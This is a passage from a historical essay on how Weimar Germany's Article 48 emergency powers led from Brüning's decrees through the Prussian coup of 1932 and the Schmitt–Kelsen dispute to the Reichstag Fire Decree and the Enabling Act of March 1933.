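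Ministries adapted as well. A minister who expected a decree did not have to draft a bill that could survive a committee, and the public learned the details only when the government announced them. The government numbered its economic decrees, officially calling the one of December 1931 the "Fourth", and children recited a rhyme that threatened the listener with Brüning and his ninth decree. Archivportal-D lists a Chancellery file from 1930 about Labour Ministry officials who had issued a decree on salaries without authority. Another file, from June 1932, contains guidelines for announcing Article 48 decrees by radio, which suggests that officials expected to keep issuing them.

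The Reichstag met so rarely that decrees were often the only quick way to make law. In December 1931 the German Nationalists demanded that it reconvene at once to deal with the new decree, but it did not meet until late February. The government had more reason to issue decrees during long recesses, and large decrees left the Reichstag less to decide when it returned.

### Depending on the president's confidence

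A chancellor who governed by decree depended more on Hindenburg's signature than on votes in the Reichstag. A majority there still tolerated Brüning when Hindenburg demanded his resignation on 29 May 1932, only weeks after Brüning had campaigned for the president's re-election. The immediate quarrel was over a plan to settle farmers on land east of the Elbe, which angered the large landowners there. General Kurt von Schleicher, Hindenburg's adviser and the army's main political strategist, had also turned against Brüning over the ban on the SA, because he hoped to bring the Nazis into a more authoritarian government as junior partners.

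Blomeyer regards this change of chancellor as a dividing line, because Papen and Schleicher had no Reichstag majority willing to tolerate their decrees. Papen stayed in office after his defeat there in September, and fell in December when Hindenburg gave way to Schleicher's objections.

Hindenburg did not offer these powers to everyone. When he negotiated with Hitler in November 1932, he insisted that Hitler first find a majority in parliament, which he had never asked of Papen, because he feared that a presidential cabinet under Hitler would become a party dictatorship. According to the official statement that Schneider prints, Hitler replied that he expected to obtain an enabling act from the Reichstag. The talks failed. The main obstacle to Hitler's gaining the emergency powers was therefore Hindenburg's judgement of him, and it lasted only about ten more weeks.

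### The plans to postpone elections

After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the 608 Reichstag seats, enough to annul any decree, but they would never form a government together. Papen and his ministers expected another election to produce much the same result. On 30 August, Hindenburg agreed to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the sixty days that Article 25 allowed.

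Article 48 gave him no authority to do this. Even Schmitt, who read the clause very broadly, had said in 1924 that the president could not delay an election. Blomeyer concludes that the emergency clause could by then no longer deal with the crisis, and that only an unwritten right of necessity, standing above the constitution, could have justified such a step, if anything could. The best argument for the step was that the constitution let a hostile majority paralyse every government. But Papen also wanted a new constitution with a weaker parliament, so his plan is hard to see as a temporary measure to protect the old one.

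Two days after its defeat of 12 September, the cabinet decided that the moment was wrong for postponing the election, and Germans voted on time in November. The Nazis lost seats, but together with the Communists they could still block legislation.

Papen revived the plan in early December, proposing to postpone elections indefinitely and suppress the opposition by force. Hindenburg was prepared to let him try. Schleicher, now defence minister, had asked Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott to test in a war game whether the army could cope. Ott told the cabinet on 2 December that the army could not hold the country against a general strike and risings by both Nazis and Communists while also guarding the eastern border. Schleicher wanted Papen gone, so he had a motive for presenting a bleak scenario, but the ministers found it convincing. Hindenburg did not want to risk a civil war, so he dismissed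 Papen.

Schleicher, the new chancellor, first sought support across the parties and the trade unions. Schneider notes that his government also meant to ask the Reichstag for an enabling act to fight unemployment. Neither effort produced a majority. In January 1933 Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag without holding an election within sixty days, a request he had helped to block when Papen made it. Ludwig Kaas, the leader of the Centre Party, wrote to Schleicher on 26 January that this would breach the constitution. By then Papen was offering Hindenburg an alternative, a cabinet under Hitler with conservatives in most of the ministries. Hindenburg refused Schleicher's request, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January.

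None of the three plans to break the sixty-day limit was carried out, although Hindenburg had been willing to go ahead with the first two. The first was dropped because the cabinet was cautious, and the second because the army had doubts. Hindenburg himself rejected the plan only in January, when he had an alternative that appeared to be legal.

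## The courts and the Prussian case of 1932

The plans to postpone elections were never carried out, but on 20 July 1932 Hindenburg and Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia. Prussia sued, and the Staatsgerichtshof had to decide how far judges could enforce the article's limits against a president.

### The removal of the Prussian government

Social Democrats had led Prussia almost continuously since 1919. In the state election of April 1932, their coalition with the Centre fell to about 160 seats, while the Nazis and German Nationalists together won about 200. The 57 Communists would support neither side, so nobody had a majority. The minister-president, Otto Braun, and his cabinet resigned but stayed on as caretakers.

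The coalition had also made its government harder to replace. On 12 April, shortly before the election, it changed the Prussian parliament's rules so that a new minister-president needed an absolute majority, where a relative majority could previously have been enough. The change was plainly meant to keep the Nazis out, and the Reich's lawyers later stressed it in their arguments.

In mid-June Papen's government lifted the ban on the SA but kept the ban on the Communists' paramilitary force, the Red Front. On 28 June it stopped the Länder from imposing their own bans on Nazi organisations. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, puts the toll of the street fighting at 99 dead and more than a thousand wounded. The worst day was 17 July, when about seven thousand Nazis tried to march through a Communist district of Altona, near Hamburg, and 17 or 18 people died.

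According to Dyzenhaus, Papen had obtained the decree against Prussia from Hindenburg on 14 July and was waiting for an outbreak of violence to justify using it. So Altona can't have persuaded the president that there was an emergency, although by the 14th there had already been weeks of fighting to point to.

The decree, the *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), cited the first two paragraphs of Article 48 without explaining how either applied. Papen gave his reasons on the radio the same day. Vita (2017), in *¿Quién debe ser el guardián de la Constitución?*, reports that he accused Prussia of lacking the will to fight Communist attacks on the foundations of state, Church and family. So the charge under the first paragraph was that Prussia had neglected its duty to the Reich by favouring the Communists over the Nazis, and the charge under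 the second was that public order had broken down.

Papen became Reich commissioner for Prussia, dismissed Braun and Severing, and took over the ministries and the police. A second decree placed Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg under Schleicher, the defence minister.

The Prussian ministers considered armed resistance and decided against it. Braun and Severing thought resistance would fail and that ordering it would be irresponsible. The historians Karl Dietrich Bracher and Erich Eyck later called their decision a serious mistake. Social Democratic deputies under Breitscheid moved in the Reichstag to have the decree lifted, but the Reichstag hardly sat that year, so in practice the court was the only remaining way to challenge the decree.

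Prussia first asked for an injunction to stop Papen from acting as commissioner until the judges had ruled. The court refused on 25 July because an injunction would pre-empt the final decision and, Vita adds, because the judges saw no danger in waiting. They badly misjudged the danger. Dyzenhaus considers the three months that followed more than long enough to destroy Prussia's republican institutions, and no later ruling could easily have restored them.

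### The parties and their lawyers

The court heard the case in Leipzig on 10–14 and 17 October. Bavaria and Baden joined Prussia because they too had caretaker governments and could expect the same treatment.

| Party | Lawyers |
|---|---|
| Prussia and its removed ministers | Arnold Brecht and Hermann Badt, senior officials; Gerhard Anschütz and Friedrich Giese, professors |
| Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament | Hermann Heller, professor |
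| Centre Party in the Prussian parliament | Hans Peters, professor |
| Bavaria | Hans Nawiasky, Heinrich von Jan and Theodor Maunz |
| Baden | Hermann Fecht and Ernst Walz |
| The Reich | Georg Gottheiner and Werner Hoche, officials; Carl Schmitt, Erwin Jacobi and Carl Bilfinger, professors |

Erwin Bumke, the president of the Reichsgericht, presided over six other judges, three from his own court and three from the administrative courts. Vita stresses that men like these had trained under the empire, held their posts for life and mostly felt little loyalty to the republic. This background probably influenced what they were prepared to do to Hindenburg, but they still rejected the government's main accusation.

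### The arguments

Brecht opened Prussia's case by quoting Schmitt, who was representing the Reich. In *Legalität und Legitimität*, published that summer, Schmitt had argued that a parliamentary state destroys itself if it gives an equal chance of power to a party that means to abolish parliament. Brecht said that Prussia had acted on this reasoning. He argued that the Nazis would never give up power once they had it, so the Prussian government was entitled to use every lawful means to keep them from getting it.

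Schmitt replied that Brecht had missed the real question, which was who should decide whether a party was an enemy of the state. He argued that a party competing for power would decide in its own interest, so only a government independent of the parties could make that judgment. Heller pointed out that Papen's government had no mandate from the Reichstag, but on Schmitt's theory the lack of a mandate qualified it to judge.

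Schmitt and Heller also disagreed about how the first two paragraphs of Article 48 fitted together. Schmitt treated them as a single structure for protecting the unity of the Reich. He thought a Land had to follow the national government's policy when civil war threatened. If it did not, the president could compel it under the first paragraph and restore order under the second. Heller argued that if Prussia had not neglected its duties, it was willing and able to keep order itself, so the president had no reason to take over under the second paragraph either.

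Heller had set out his legal case in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* on 10 August. He did not dispute that the president could act against a Land, but he thought an unlimited legal power was a contradiction in terms, since the constitution that granted the power also had to limit it. He proposed several tests:

- The disorder had to be worse in Prussia than in the Länder that the president had left alone.
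- The Prussian government had to be unwilling or unable to deal with it.
- The measures had to be necessary for restoring order, and temporary. They also had to leave the basic organisation of the constitution intact.
- The Reich had to have no milder means available. It could have given Prussia a hearing first, or used Article 15, under which the national government could demand that a Land correct its administration and either side could take a disagreement to court.

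Vita compares this to the proportionality test that many constitutional courts use today, in which judges ask whether a measure suits its purpose, whether a milder one would work, and whether the gain justifies the harm. Courts can use such a test to review an emergency measure without deciding anew whether an emergency exists.

In the courtroom Heller was angrier and more political. He pressed the allegation of a bargain with the Nazis, which would have made the decree an abuse of power. Bumke asked him whether such a bargain mattered under the second paragraph, and whether he really denied that public order in Prussia had been in danger. Heller answered that order had been disturbed in Germany ever since 1914, and that the court had to ask whether the trouble in Prussia was serious enough to justify abolishing its government. This was a good answer, but it did not fit well with Brecht's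 assurance to the court that Prussia did not question Hindenburg's integrity or the Reich government's motives, and Bumke exploited the difference.

Schmitt (1932) argued in his closing speech in *Prussia contra Reich* that the removed ministers had no right to speak for Prussia. If the president had lawfully appointed a commissioner, the commissioner was now the government of Prussia, and Braun's cabinet could not invoke the Land's autonomy on its own behalf. An unfit guardian, he said, cannot resist removal by appealing to the independence of what he was guarding. He also presented the decree as a defence of Prussian autonomy, because a party organised across the whole country might occupy a Land and run it for its own purposes.

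The argument is circular because it assumes that the appointment was lawful, which was the question before the court. Schmitt answered that the court was a guardian of the constitution, but only in questions suited to judges. He held that the decision to appoint a commissioner was political, and that the president was the guardian in such decisions, "within certain boundaries".

### What the court decided

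Bumke announced the judgment on 25 October. Kemberger Zeitung's *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932) printed the ruling and a summary of the reasons he read out.

| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Could the removed ministers represent Prussia in court? | Yes |
| Could the party groups sue the Reich? | No |
| Had Prussia failed in its duties under the first paragraph? | No |
| Was public order seriously disturbed under the second paragraph? | Yes, obviously |
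| Could the president give the ministers' powers to a commissioner? | Yes, temporarily |
| Could the commissioner represent Prussia in the Reichstag or Reichsrat, before the Prussian parliament, or towards other Länder? | No |
| Would the court list measures that Article 48 could never justify? | No, except on representation |

Some of the Reich's accusations under the first paragraph concerned subordinates, whose conduct did not count as a breach by Prussia. The change in the parliament's rules did not involve a duty to the Reich. Severing had criticised the national government, but not sharply enough to violate Prussia's duty of loyalty.

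The court used the disorder in Prussia to justify almost everything else. The judges held that, given the scale of the danger, the president could reasonably conclude that controlling the police was not enough and that he needed to combine the whole power of the Reich and Prussia under a single authority. They did not explain why restoring order in the streets required control of Prussian schools, for example. They also thought it made no difference if the Reich's own policies had helped cause the disorder. A government could therefore let a paramilitary force back onto the streets and then use the resulting violence to justify removing the Land government that had to police it.

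Even the limit on permanent removal mattered less than it seems. Papen had addressed Braun in a letter as the former minister-president, and the court concluded that the government had originally meant to remove the ministers for good. The government's lawyers later claimed that the removal was only temporary, and the judges upheld that version of the decree despite the original intention. The ruling permitted the commissioner to take over the ministers' powers only temporarily, contrary to Vita's suggestion that it allowed permanent removal, but it set no date for returning those powers.

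The court's firmest limit was to leave Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat with Braun's government, which protected the other Länder more than Prussia. The chamber could not function if nobody cast those votes, and if the commissioner cast them, the national government would gain votes in a body that existed to represent the Länder. The judges expected friction between the ministers and the commissioner, and noted that if the ministers caused it by violating their duties, the president could use the first paragraph of Article 48 against them.

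### Two governments in Prussia

Both sides claimed to have won. The Reich government regarded the judgment as fully confirming the decree and said that all its measures would stand. Braun's side called the judgment a great success. Bavaria was pleased that an emergency decree could not abolish a Land's independence. According to Vita, Schmitt took the outcome as a professional and personal defeat, although his client, the Reich government, kept control of Prussia.

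The Kemberger Zeitung called the practical result plain nonsense. Franz Bracht, who ran Prussia for Papen, could instruct a district official in the morning, and an hour later Severing's representative could tell the Prussian parliament the opposite. The paper, like the court, thought the parliament should end the confusion by electing a new government, but the parliament still had no majority for one.

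The commissioners had the officials, the money and the police, and they carried on as before, as the Weimarer Republik timeline *October 1932* records. Braun's cabinet kept the right to speak and vote for Prussia but no longer governed it. On 6 February 1933, a week after Hitler became chancellor, Hindenburg signed a decree that transferred those rights to the commissioner. Papen, by then vice-chancellor and again commissioner for Prussia, countersigned it. The Nazis were soon using the police force that the court had allowed Papen to take from their strongest opponents.

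### Who should guard the constitution

The lawyers in Leipzig were continuing a dispute that Schmitt and Hans Kelsen had begun several years earlier. Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, had helped write his country's 1920 constitution and had served on its constitutional court. In *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, Kelsen (1929) treated constitutional review as one of the ordinary means of keeping a state within the law. A constitution binds governments and parliaments as a statute binds officials, but if nobody can annul unconstitutional acts, it is not binding in practice.

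In a 1929 article, which he expanded into the book *Der Hüter der Verfassung* ("The Guardian of the Constitution") in 1931, Schmitt objected to making a court the guardian of the constitution. He argued that courts have authority because they apply rules whose meaning is reasonably settled. But serious constitutional disputes arise where the meaning is not settled, so a court that resolves them makes a political decision while claiming only to apply the law. Judges do not answer to voters for such decisions. Once politicians notice how much depends on the court, they will try to fill it with their own people, and it will lose the independence that made it attractive as a guardian.

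Schmitt argued that parliament could not guard the constitution either, because parties and interest groups had divided the state among themselves. He thought the president could, because the whole nation elected him, his term was longer than the Reichstag's, and he did not need a coalition to stay in office. Schmitt drew on the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who had described the constitutional monarch as a neutral power that mediates between the other powers. Korsch (1932), in *Carl Schmitt*, reviewed the book from the Marxist left but still called it thoughtful and well researched.

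Schmitt's proposal was less far-fetched in 1931 than it looks now. The Reichstag had no governing majority, and even the Social Democrats supported Hindenburg's re-election in spring 1932 because he was the candidate most likely to beat Hitler. But Schmitt may have meant presidential rule as more than a stopgap. In *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt* (Meierhenrich and Simons 2016), the legal scholar Ulrich K. Preuß argues that Schmitt had thought it the right constitution for Germany from the beginning, even in ordinary times.

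Kelsen answered Schmitt in *Wer soll der Hüter der Verfassung sein?* (1931, reissued in 2019). He argued that a constitution needs a guardian against whoever is most able to break it, and under Article 48 that was the president, acting with his cabinet. Schmitt's proposal therefore made the president the judge of his own acts. The president was not above the parties either, since he owed his election to party campaigns. Kelsen feared that Schmitt's theory would end in an "apotheosis" of Article 48, in which a president could treat parliamentary democracy itself as the danger to public order.

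He accepted that judging is partly political. Every judge has some discretion, he argued, and judging differs from lawmaking only in degree. If a constitution's wording is so vague that a court would have to govern, the remedy is to draft it more precisely. A court's advantage is that it normally has no share in the disputed power.

Schmitt and Kelsen both relied on the principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Schmitt applied it to the Prussian Social Democrats, who wanted to decide whether their Nazi rivals were enemies of the state, while Kelsen applied it to the president and cabinet. The events of July 1932 support Kelsen more, because Papen's cabinet chose which paramilitary force to legalise, asked for the decree and received the powers. Vinx adds in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that a presidential guardian gives individuals and minorities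 no adequate protection, and it is hard to see whom they could turn to if the president acted against them.

But Schmitt's warning about courts has some merit. The judges in Leipzig had to make a political decision with little guidance from the constitution, and they looked for a compromise.

### Kelsen, Heller and the judgment

Kelsen thought the court had been right to examine whether the conditions of Article 48 were met, and wrong in almost everything that followed. The judges sometimes treated the president's discretion as unlimited and sometimes as limited, without a consistent reason. He found no legal basis for the court's distinction between Prussia's internal government, which the president could take over, and its representation, which he could not. He also asked how ministers could represent a Land when somebody else ran its entire administration.

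He also found a technical flaw in the judgment, which held the decree valid "insofar as" it respected certain limits but did not say which provisions were void. Hindenburg had to carry out the judgment, but because it did not specify what to repeal or rewrite, he could avoid acting without openly disobeying it.

Kelsen then excused the judges and blamed the constitution, which had created no court properly equipped to control the use of Article 48 and had left its limits to a statute that was never enacted. Without that statute, he concluded, the text could be read narrowly or broadly, even so broadly that the president could turn the federation into a unitary state. He thought upholding the decree completely would at least have produced a workable administration, unlike the court's "golden middle way".

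Dyzenhaus finds this retreat revealing because Kelsen had argued for years that a court should keep the president within the law, yet when a court had the chance, his theory gave it no legal reason to rule against the president. Kelsen held that where the legal text doesn't settle a question, officials decide by their own political and ethical views, and legal science cannot call one outcome correct. On that view, Schmitt's reading of Article 48 was politically bad but not legally wrong. Kelsen could reply that he was being honest about what the text settled, and that the constitution does not contain a limit just because someone wants one.

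Dyzenhaus prefers the position of Heller, who held that written rules make sense only in light of the principles behind them, which in the Weimar constitution included democracy and equality before the law. An emergency power exists to restore normal constitutional life, which in Germany meant parliamentary democracy. A decree that treated a democratic party's share in government as the danger was therefore invalid, however violent the streets were. The judges could reach this result without the missing statute, because the power's purpose already limited it. Heller warned them that upholding the decree would mean accepting that Social Democrats in government were themselves a threat to public order.

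Heller's approach depends heavily on the judges. A court that disliked the republic could find different principles behind its constitution, such as national unity or a strong state. In 1928 Heller had opposed Kelsen's plea for a constitutional court, and like many Social Democrats he feared that conservative judges would use such powers to block social reform. By October 1932 the Reichstag was unable to act, and a court was the only body he could turn to.

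It is also uncertain how much a ruling for Prussia would have achieved. Dyzenhaus concedes that its direct effect might have been small by then. He thinks it would still have mattered, because Papen, Schleicher and Hindenburg all wanted their actions to look lawful, and Hitler's later claim to have taken power legally would have looked weaker. Vita reports Hans Mommsen's view that even the actual judgment kept Hindenburg within the constitution afterwards. That view seems too generous, since less than six weeks later Hindenburg was ready to let Papen postpone elections.

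## From emergency decree to dictatorship, February and March 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, two days after Schleicher resigned. The only other Nazis in the cabinet were Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, and Göring, who took charge of the Prussian interior ministry and its police. Papen was vice-chancellor, and Hugenberg held the ministries of economics and agriculture. The government had no majority in the Reichstag, but less than eight weeks later it could make laws, including laws that departed from the constitution, without the approval of the Reichstag or the president.

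### The campaign and the first decrees

The new ministers discussed an enabling act at their first meeting, on the afternoon of 30 January, but the government lacked the two-thirds majority needed to pass it. According to the cabinet minutes that Morsey (2010) reprints in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, Hugenberg wanted to suppress the Communist Party first. Hitler feared that a ban would set off a general strike, and preferred a new election. The next day Papen proposed that they decide at once that this election would be the last and that Germany would never return to parliamentary government. Hitler promised both, and added that the election result would not change the composition of the cabinet. The leading conservatives in the cabinet therefore also wanted to end parliamentary rule, though they expected to keep more power than they did.

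Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, with the election due on 5 March. Until the new Reichstag met, no parliament could annul an emergency decree. By 23 March he had issued twenty.

The decree of 4 February, "for the Protection of the German People", let the authorities ban newspapers and meetings, which badly hurt the opposition parties during the campaign. Little of it was new. Raithel and Strenge, in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, trace it to a draft that Papen's government had prepared during a strike of Berlin transport workers in November 1932 and never used. That draft was itself compiled from older decrees. The decree of 4 February still left some legal remedies. For instance, Frick could ask a Land government to ban a newspaper, but a panel of the Reichsgericht could release the Land from complying.

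### The fire and the night after it

Shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February, the Reichstag building caught fire. Police arrested a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside it, and historians have argued ever since about whether he acted alone. The historian Martin Broszat warned in 1960 that this quarrel distracted from something more important, the decree issued the next day.

By about eleven that night the Nazi leaders had ordered the police to arrest all Communist deputies and party officials, and banned all Communist newspapers. The police at first relied on the decree of 4 February. Ludwig Grauert, who ran the police department of the Prussian interior ministry, later said he had suggested a new decree "against arson and acts of terror" at a meeting late that night. He apparently wanted a legal basis for the arrests, so the government had chosen its measures before it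 had the emergency powers to cover them.

The cabinet met the next morning. Göring reported on plans for terrorist attacks that his police had supposedly found at the Communist headquarters on 23 February. So the evidence for a wider uprising came from the minister whose police were already making the arrests. Frick then presented a draft decree. He said he had first meant to extend the decree of 4 February but had then modelled the draft on the July 1932 decree that put Berlin and Brandenburg under the army during Papen's takeover of Prussia.

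The minutes record no objection to suspending the seven basic rights, and the ministers argued only about the clause on the Länder. Papen warned that it would provoke resistance in the south, and in the afternoon he suggested that the president should decide when to use it. He even said Bavaria might proclaim its crown prince king. The defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, played down the danger, and Papen settled for new wording that gave the power to the whole government instead of the interior minister alone.

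Hindenburg signed the decree that evening. Nobody recorded his reasons, although his state secretary, Otto Meissner, later defended the signature by pointing to similar decrees under Ebert. The Bavarian minister-president, Held, had telegraphed that his Land needed no emergency measures. Hindenburg replied the same evening that he did not intend a state of emergency for the whole country, only a special decree against Communist agitation. But the decree applied everywhere and suspended every right that Article 48 allowed him to. Raithel and Strenge think the president, who was 85, may have believed his own assurance.

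### The decree clause by clause

The preamble cited the second paragraph of Article 48 and gave the decree's purpose as defence against "communist acts of violence endangering the state". Earlier decrees of this breadth had used neutral wording about restoring public security and order. The authorities did not treat the naming of one political enemy as a limit, although some newspapers insisted that it was one. On 3 March the Prussian interior ministry extended the measures to anyone who cooperated with the Communists or supported their aims, even indirectly. Officials later used the decree against church groups and opponents of vaccination.

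Section 1 suspended the seven rights "until further notice" and allowed the authorities to go beyond the ordinary legal limits when they detained people, searched homes, opened letters, seized property or banned newspapers, meetings and associations. Raithel and Strenge found that its wording came from the republic, though historians have quoted this section more than any other, usually as proof of a break with the republic. The justice ministry had drafted a model emergency decree in the summer of 1919, and Ebert used its clause on rights, almost word for word, in more than a dozen regional decrees by 1921.

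Section 2 allowed the national government to exercise the powers of a Land government temporarily if the Land failed to take the measures needed to restore order. The same cabinet that judged whether the Land had failed then took over its powers. Section 3 required Land and local officials to obey the cabinet's orders.

Section 4 punished disobedience with at least a month in prison or a fine, and with death if it had killed someone and there were no mitigating circumstances. Section 5 introduced the death penalty for crimes that had carried life imprisonment, among them high treason, arson and causing explosions. It also allowed the death penalty for plotting to kill a member of the government, armed rioting and taking political hostages. Most of this came from the 1919 model and the decree of September 1923. Franz Gürtner, the conservative justice minister, had asked for some of the additions.

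The emergency decree of February 1933 left out a customary sentence. In the decrees of 1923 and 1932, that sentence had limited the harsher penalties to crimes committed after publication. The omission did not make the new penalties retroactive, because the general ban on retroactive punishment still held, but it may have been an early sign that the government wanted to execute van der Lubbe.

Section 6 brought the decree into force on the day of its publication. No section said when it would end.

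### What the government copied and what it added

The decree closely resembled Ebert's decree of 26 September 1923, Frick's model of July 1932, and a draft of 24 November 1932 that the defence ministry wrote for Ott's war game.

| | September 1923 | July 1932 | Draft, November 1932 | February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Whole country | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole country | Whole country |
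| Rights suspended | All seven | All seven | All seven | All seven |
| Who held executive power | Defence minister, who could pass it to commanders | Defence minister, who also controlled the region's uniformed police | The army | The national government, which could also take over a Land's powers |
| Safeguards for detainees | None for the first three months | None | None | None |
| Special courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in this decree |
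| End | Lifted after five months | Lifted after six days | Never issued | Rights suspended until 1945 |

The row on detainees contradicts a well-known defence of the republic. Arnold Brecht, who had opened Prussia's case at Leipzig, wrote in exile in 1944 that Ebert had always kept a minimum of protection when he suspended personal liberty. Ebert's decrees had applied a law of December 1916, under which a detained person had to be brought before a judge by the day after the arrest, could consult a lawyer at any time and could appeal. Brecht said the decree of February 1933 was the first since 1916 to omit these protections, and many historians repeated this claim.

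That claim is wrong, because Ebert's decree of September 1923 also left out the protection. The government restored it only in late December, after many complaints and a motion by the Social Democrats. The decree of July 1932 and the November draft lacked it as well. The historian Ulrich Kolbe pointed out the 1923 gap in 1965, but his finding had little effect on later books. Raithel and Strenge suspect that Brecht, who had helped to write several of Ebert's decrees, was partly defending his own work. How much the gap mattered in 1923 depends on how many people the army detained during those months, which nobody seems to have counted.

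An earlier decree had suspended the same seven rights with better safeguards. Ebert issued it on 11 April 1920 for much of northern and central Germany, and civilian commissioners carried it out. Detainees could take their cases to a committee of seven, four of whom had to be qualified as judges, and banned newspapers could appeal to a committee chosen by the Reichsrat. Frick's officials could have used this decree as their model, but they followed a military precedent that had no such remedies.

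Brecht also pointed out that no Reichstag was sitting in February 1933 to supervise the decree. None was sitting in July 1932 either, and in the winter of 1923–1924 the Reichstag adjourned for more than two months of the emergency.

The main change in the February decree was who held the power. Earlier decrees had given it to someone appointed for the emergency, either the army or a civilian commissioner with a defined district. The February decree named nobody, so executive power stayed with the cabinet, which was now free of most legal limits. Seeckt had asked to give up his powers in 1924 partly because governing burdened the army, but a cabinet that used emergency powers for its ordinary business had no such reason to return them.

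Section 2 also let the cabinet replace a Land's authorities without a further presidential order, a power that had belonged to the president under the first paragraph of Article 48. The decree cited only the second paragraph. This probably helped it legally, because in October 1932 the Staatsgerichtshof had reviewed the first paragraph strictly and left the second largely to the president's discretion. Two earlier decrees had also delegated powers to the interior minister, though neither came close to a general power to govern a Land. The decree of February 1924 let him act against attempts to overthrow the constitution, and that of 4 February 1933 let him request press bans.

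A civilian state of emergency would have been far weaker ten years earlier, because the Länder controlled the police. By February 1933 the national government controlled the Prussian police through Papen's takeover, and Nazis led the governments of six smaller Länder. Göring had also enrolled the SA as auxiliary police. The government therefore no longer needed the army. On 1 March Blomberg told his commanders that SA squads were marching and killing people, and that the army should stay out of it and show the nationalist parties benevolent neutrality.

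Many newspapers found the absence of soldiers and special courts reassuring. The *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal daily, took the lack of special courts as a sign that independent judges would still check the police. On 21 March the government created special courts, using an emergency decree that Brüning had obtained in October 1931 and nobody had repealed.

### The arrests and the election

German History in Documents and Images reports that thousands of Communists and Social Democrats were arrested after the fire. Voters elected 81 Communists to the new Reichstag, but the government let none of them take part. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were missing on 23 March because they were under arrest or had fled abroad. Their colleagues had moved to free ten named deputies, but the Reichstag refused.

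The decree did not win the Nazis a majority of their own. Turnout on 5 March was 88.8 per cent, and the parties won the following seats:

| Party | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis | 43.9 | 288 |
| Social Democrats | 18.3 | 120 |
| Communists | 12.3 | 81 |
| Centre | 11.2 | 73 |
| Hugenberg's Nationalists and allies | 8.0 | 53 |
| Bavarian People's Party | 2.7 | 19 |
| Others | 3.6 | 13 |

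Raithel and Strenge find it hard to say how the decree affected the election result. The campaign was hardly free by then, but the brutality of the arrests may have put some voters off. If the coalition had lost, the decree would have given it a basis for an open coup.

With 341 of 647 seats, the government could now have legislated in the ordinary way. Otto Wels, the Social Democrats' leader, told the Reichstag that a government able to rule by the constitution was also obliged to do so. This was a strong point, because chancellors since 1930 had justified their decrees by the lack of a majority. Hitler had a majority but still demanded an enabling act. He told the deputies that making the government bargain for approval case by case would defeat the purpose of the national rising.

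After the election Frick used section 2 against the Länder that the Nazis did not yet control. SA men created local disorder, and the government then sent commissioners to restore order. Frick had assured Bavaria's representative that the decree was meant to avoid such commissioners, but Bavaria had one by 9 March. Because Land governments held the votes in the Reichsrat, these takeovers also changed who controlled votes in the body that had to consider the enabling act. The decree of 6 February had already transferred Prussia's votes to the commissioner there.

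### The two-thirds majority

An enabling act that departed from the constitution required two-thirds of all members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. On 15 March, Frick told the cabinet that 432 deputies had to attend if the Communists counted as members, but only 378 if they did not. He advised against formally cancelling the Communists' seats. Göring remarked that the government could expel a few Social Democrats from the chamber if necessary.

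A boycott was the main risk. If every Communist and Social Democrat had stayed away, 446 deputies would have remained, and the absence of fifteen more would have prevented a valid vote. The coalition parties therefore proposed a rule that Göring, as president of the Reichstag, could exclude a deputy who missed a sitting without leave, and that anyone liable to exclusion would count as present. Opponents objected that this changed the constitution through the rules of procedure. The house adopted the rule on 23 March, just before the debate, but did not need it that day because 94 Social Democrats attended.

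All 94 Social Democrats present voted against the Enabling Act, and 444 deputies voted for it, more than the 359 needed for a two-thirds majority. If every missing Communist and Social Democrat had also voted no, the act would still have passed by 444 votes to 201, with 430 needed. The arrests therefore did not decide the result merely by removing votes against the act.

The absence of the Communists and 26 Social Democrats made the Centre less important than it believed. If the Centre's 72 deputies in the chamber had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did, the Enabling Act would still have passed by 13 votes. In a full house, it would have failed by 58. The Centre would have needed allies to defeat the act, and the obvious candidate was the Bavarian People's Party, whose 19 votes would have been enough. This calculation is only a rough guide, since a firm refusal by the Centre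 might have moved other small parties too, and nobody knows what the government would have done next.

### Why the Centre agreed

The government used both threats and promises. On 7 March Göring suggested telling the Centre that all its officials would lose their posts unless it supported the act. In talks on 20 and 22 March, Hitler assured its leader, Kaas, that he would respect the president's rights, the Länder, the independence of judges and the position of the churches, and would let a small committee discuss planned laws. He also made clear that he would carry out his measures anyway, if necessary by claiming a state of emergency.

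The party's minutes, also in Morsey's collection, show that its deputies knew what they were being asked to approve. Kaas told them on the morning of 23 March that a refusal would have unpleasant consequences for the party, and that the government would carry out its plans by other means. Brüning then called the act the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. He said that nobody had guaranteed Hitler's promises, and recalled that he had campaigned for Hindenburg as the guardian of the constitution. In a trial vote, 57 deputies voted for the act, 9 voted against it and 5 abstained. The minority then agreed to vote with the rest for the sake of unity.

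Hitler had repeated several of the promises in his speech that afternoon, but the written confirmation the deputies were waiting for never came. He ended the speech by inviting them to choose between peace and war. SA and SS men had surrounded the Kroll Opera House, where the Reichstag was meeting. The February decree made the threat to deputies more concrete, because the police could arrest anyone who left the building and no judge would have to hear the case.

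### What the act moved to the cabinet

The act took effect on 24 March and had five short articles.

| Power | Until then | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | Reichstag, subject to objection by the Reichsrat | The cabinet could also make them |
| Budget and borrowing | Reichstag, by law | The cabinet could decide them |
| Departing from the constitution | Two-thirds of the Reichstag | The cabinet, provided it left the Reichstag and Reichsrat in existence and the president's rights intact |
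| Treaties affecting national law | Needed parliament's consent | Needed no consent |
| Signing and publishing laws | President | Chancellor, for laws made by the cabinet |

The president lost power despite the promise to respect his rights. Every chancellor since 1930 had needed Hindenburg's signature to make law without a majority, and now the cabinet could do without it. Meissner told ministers on 15 March that Hindenburg's participation was unnecessary and that he would not ask for it. Gürtner was dismayed and thought the president's authority indispensable. Papen said he would raise the matter, but the text did not change.

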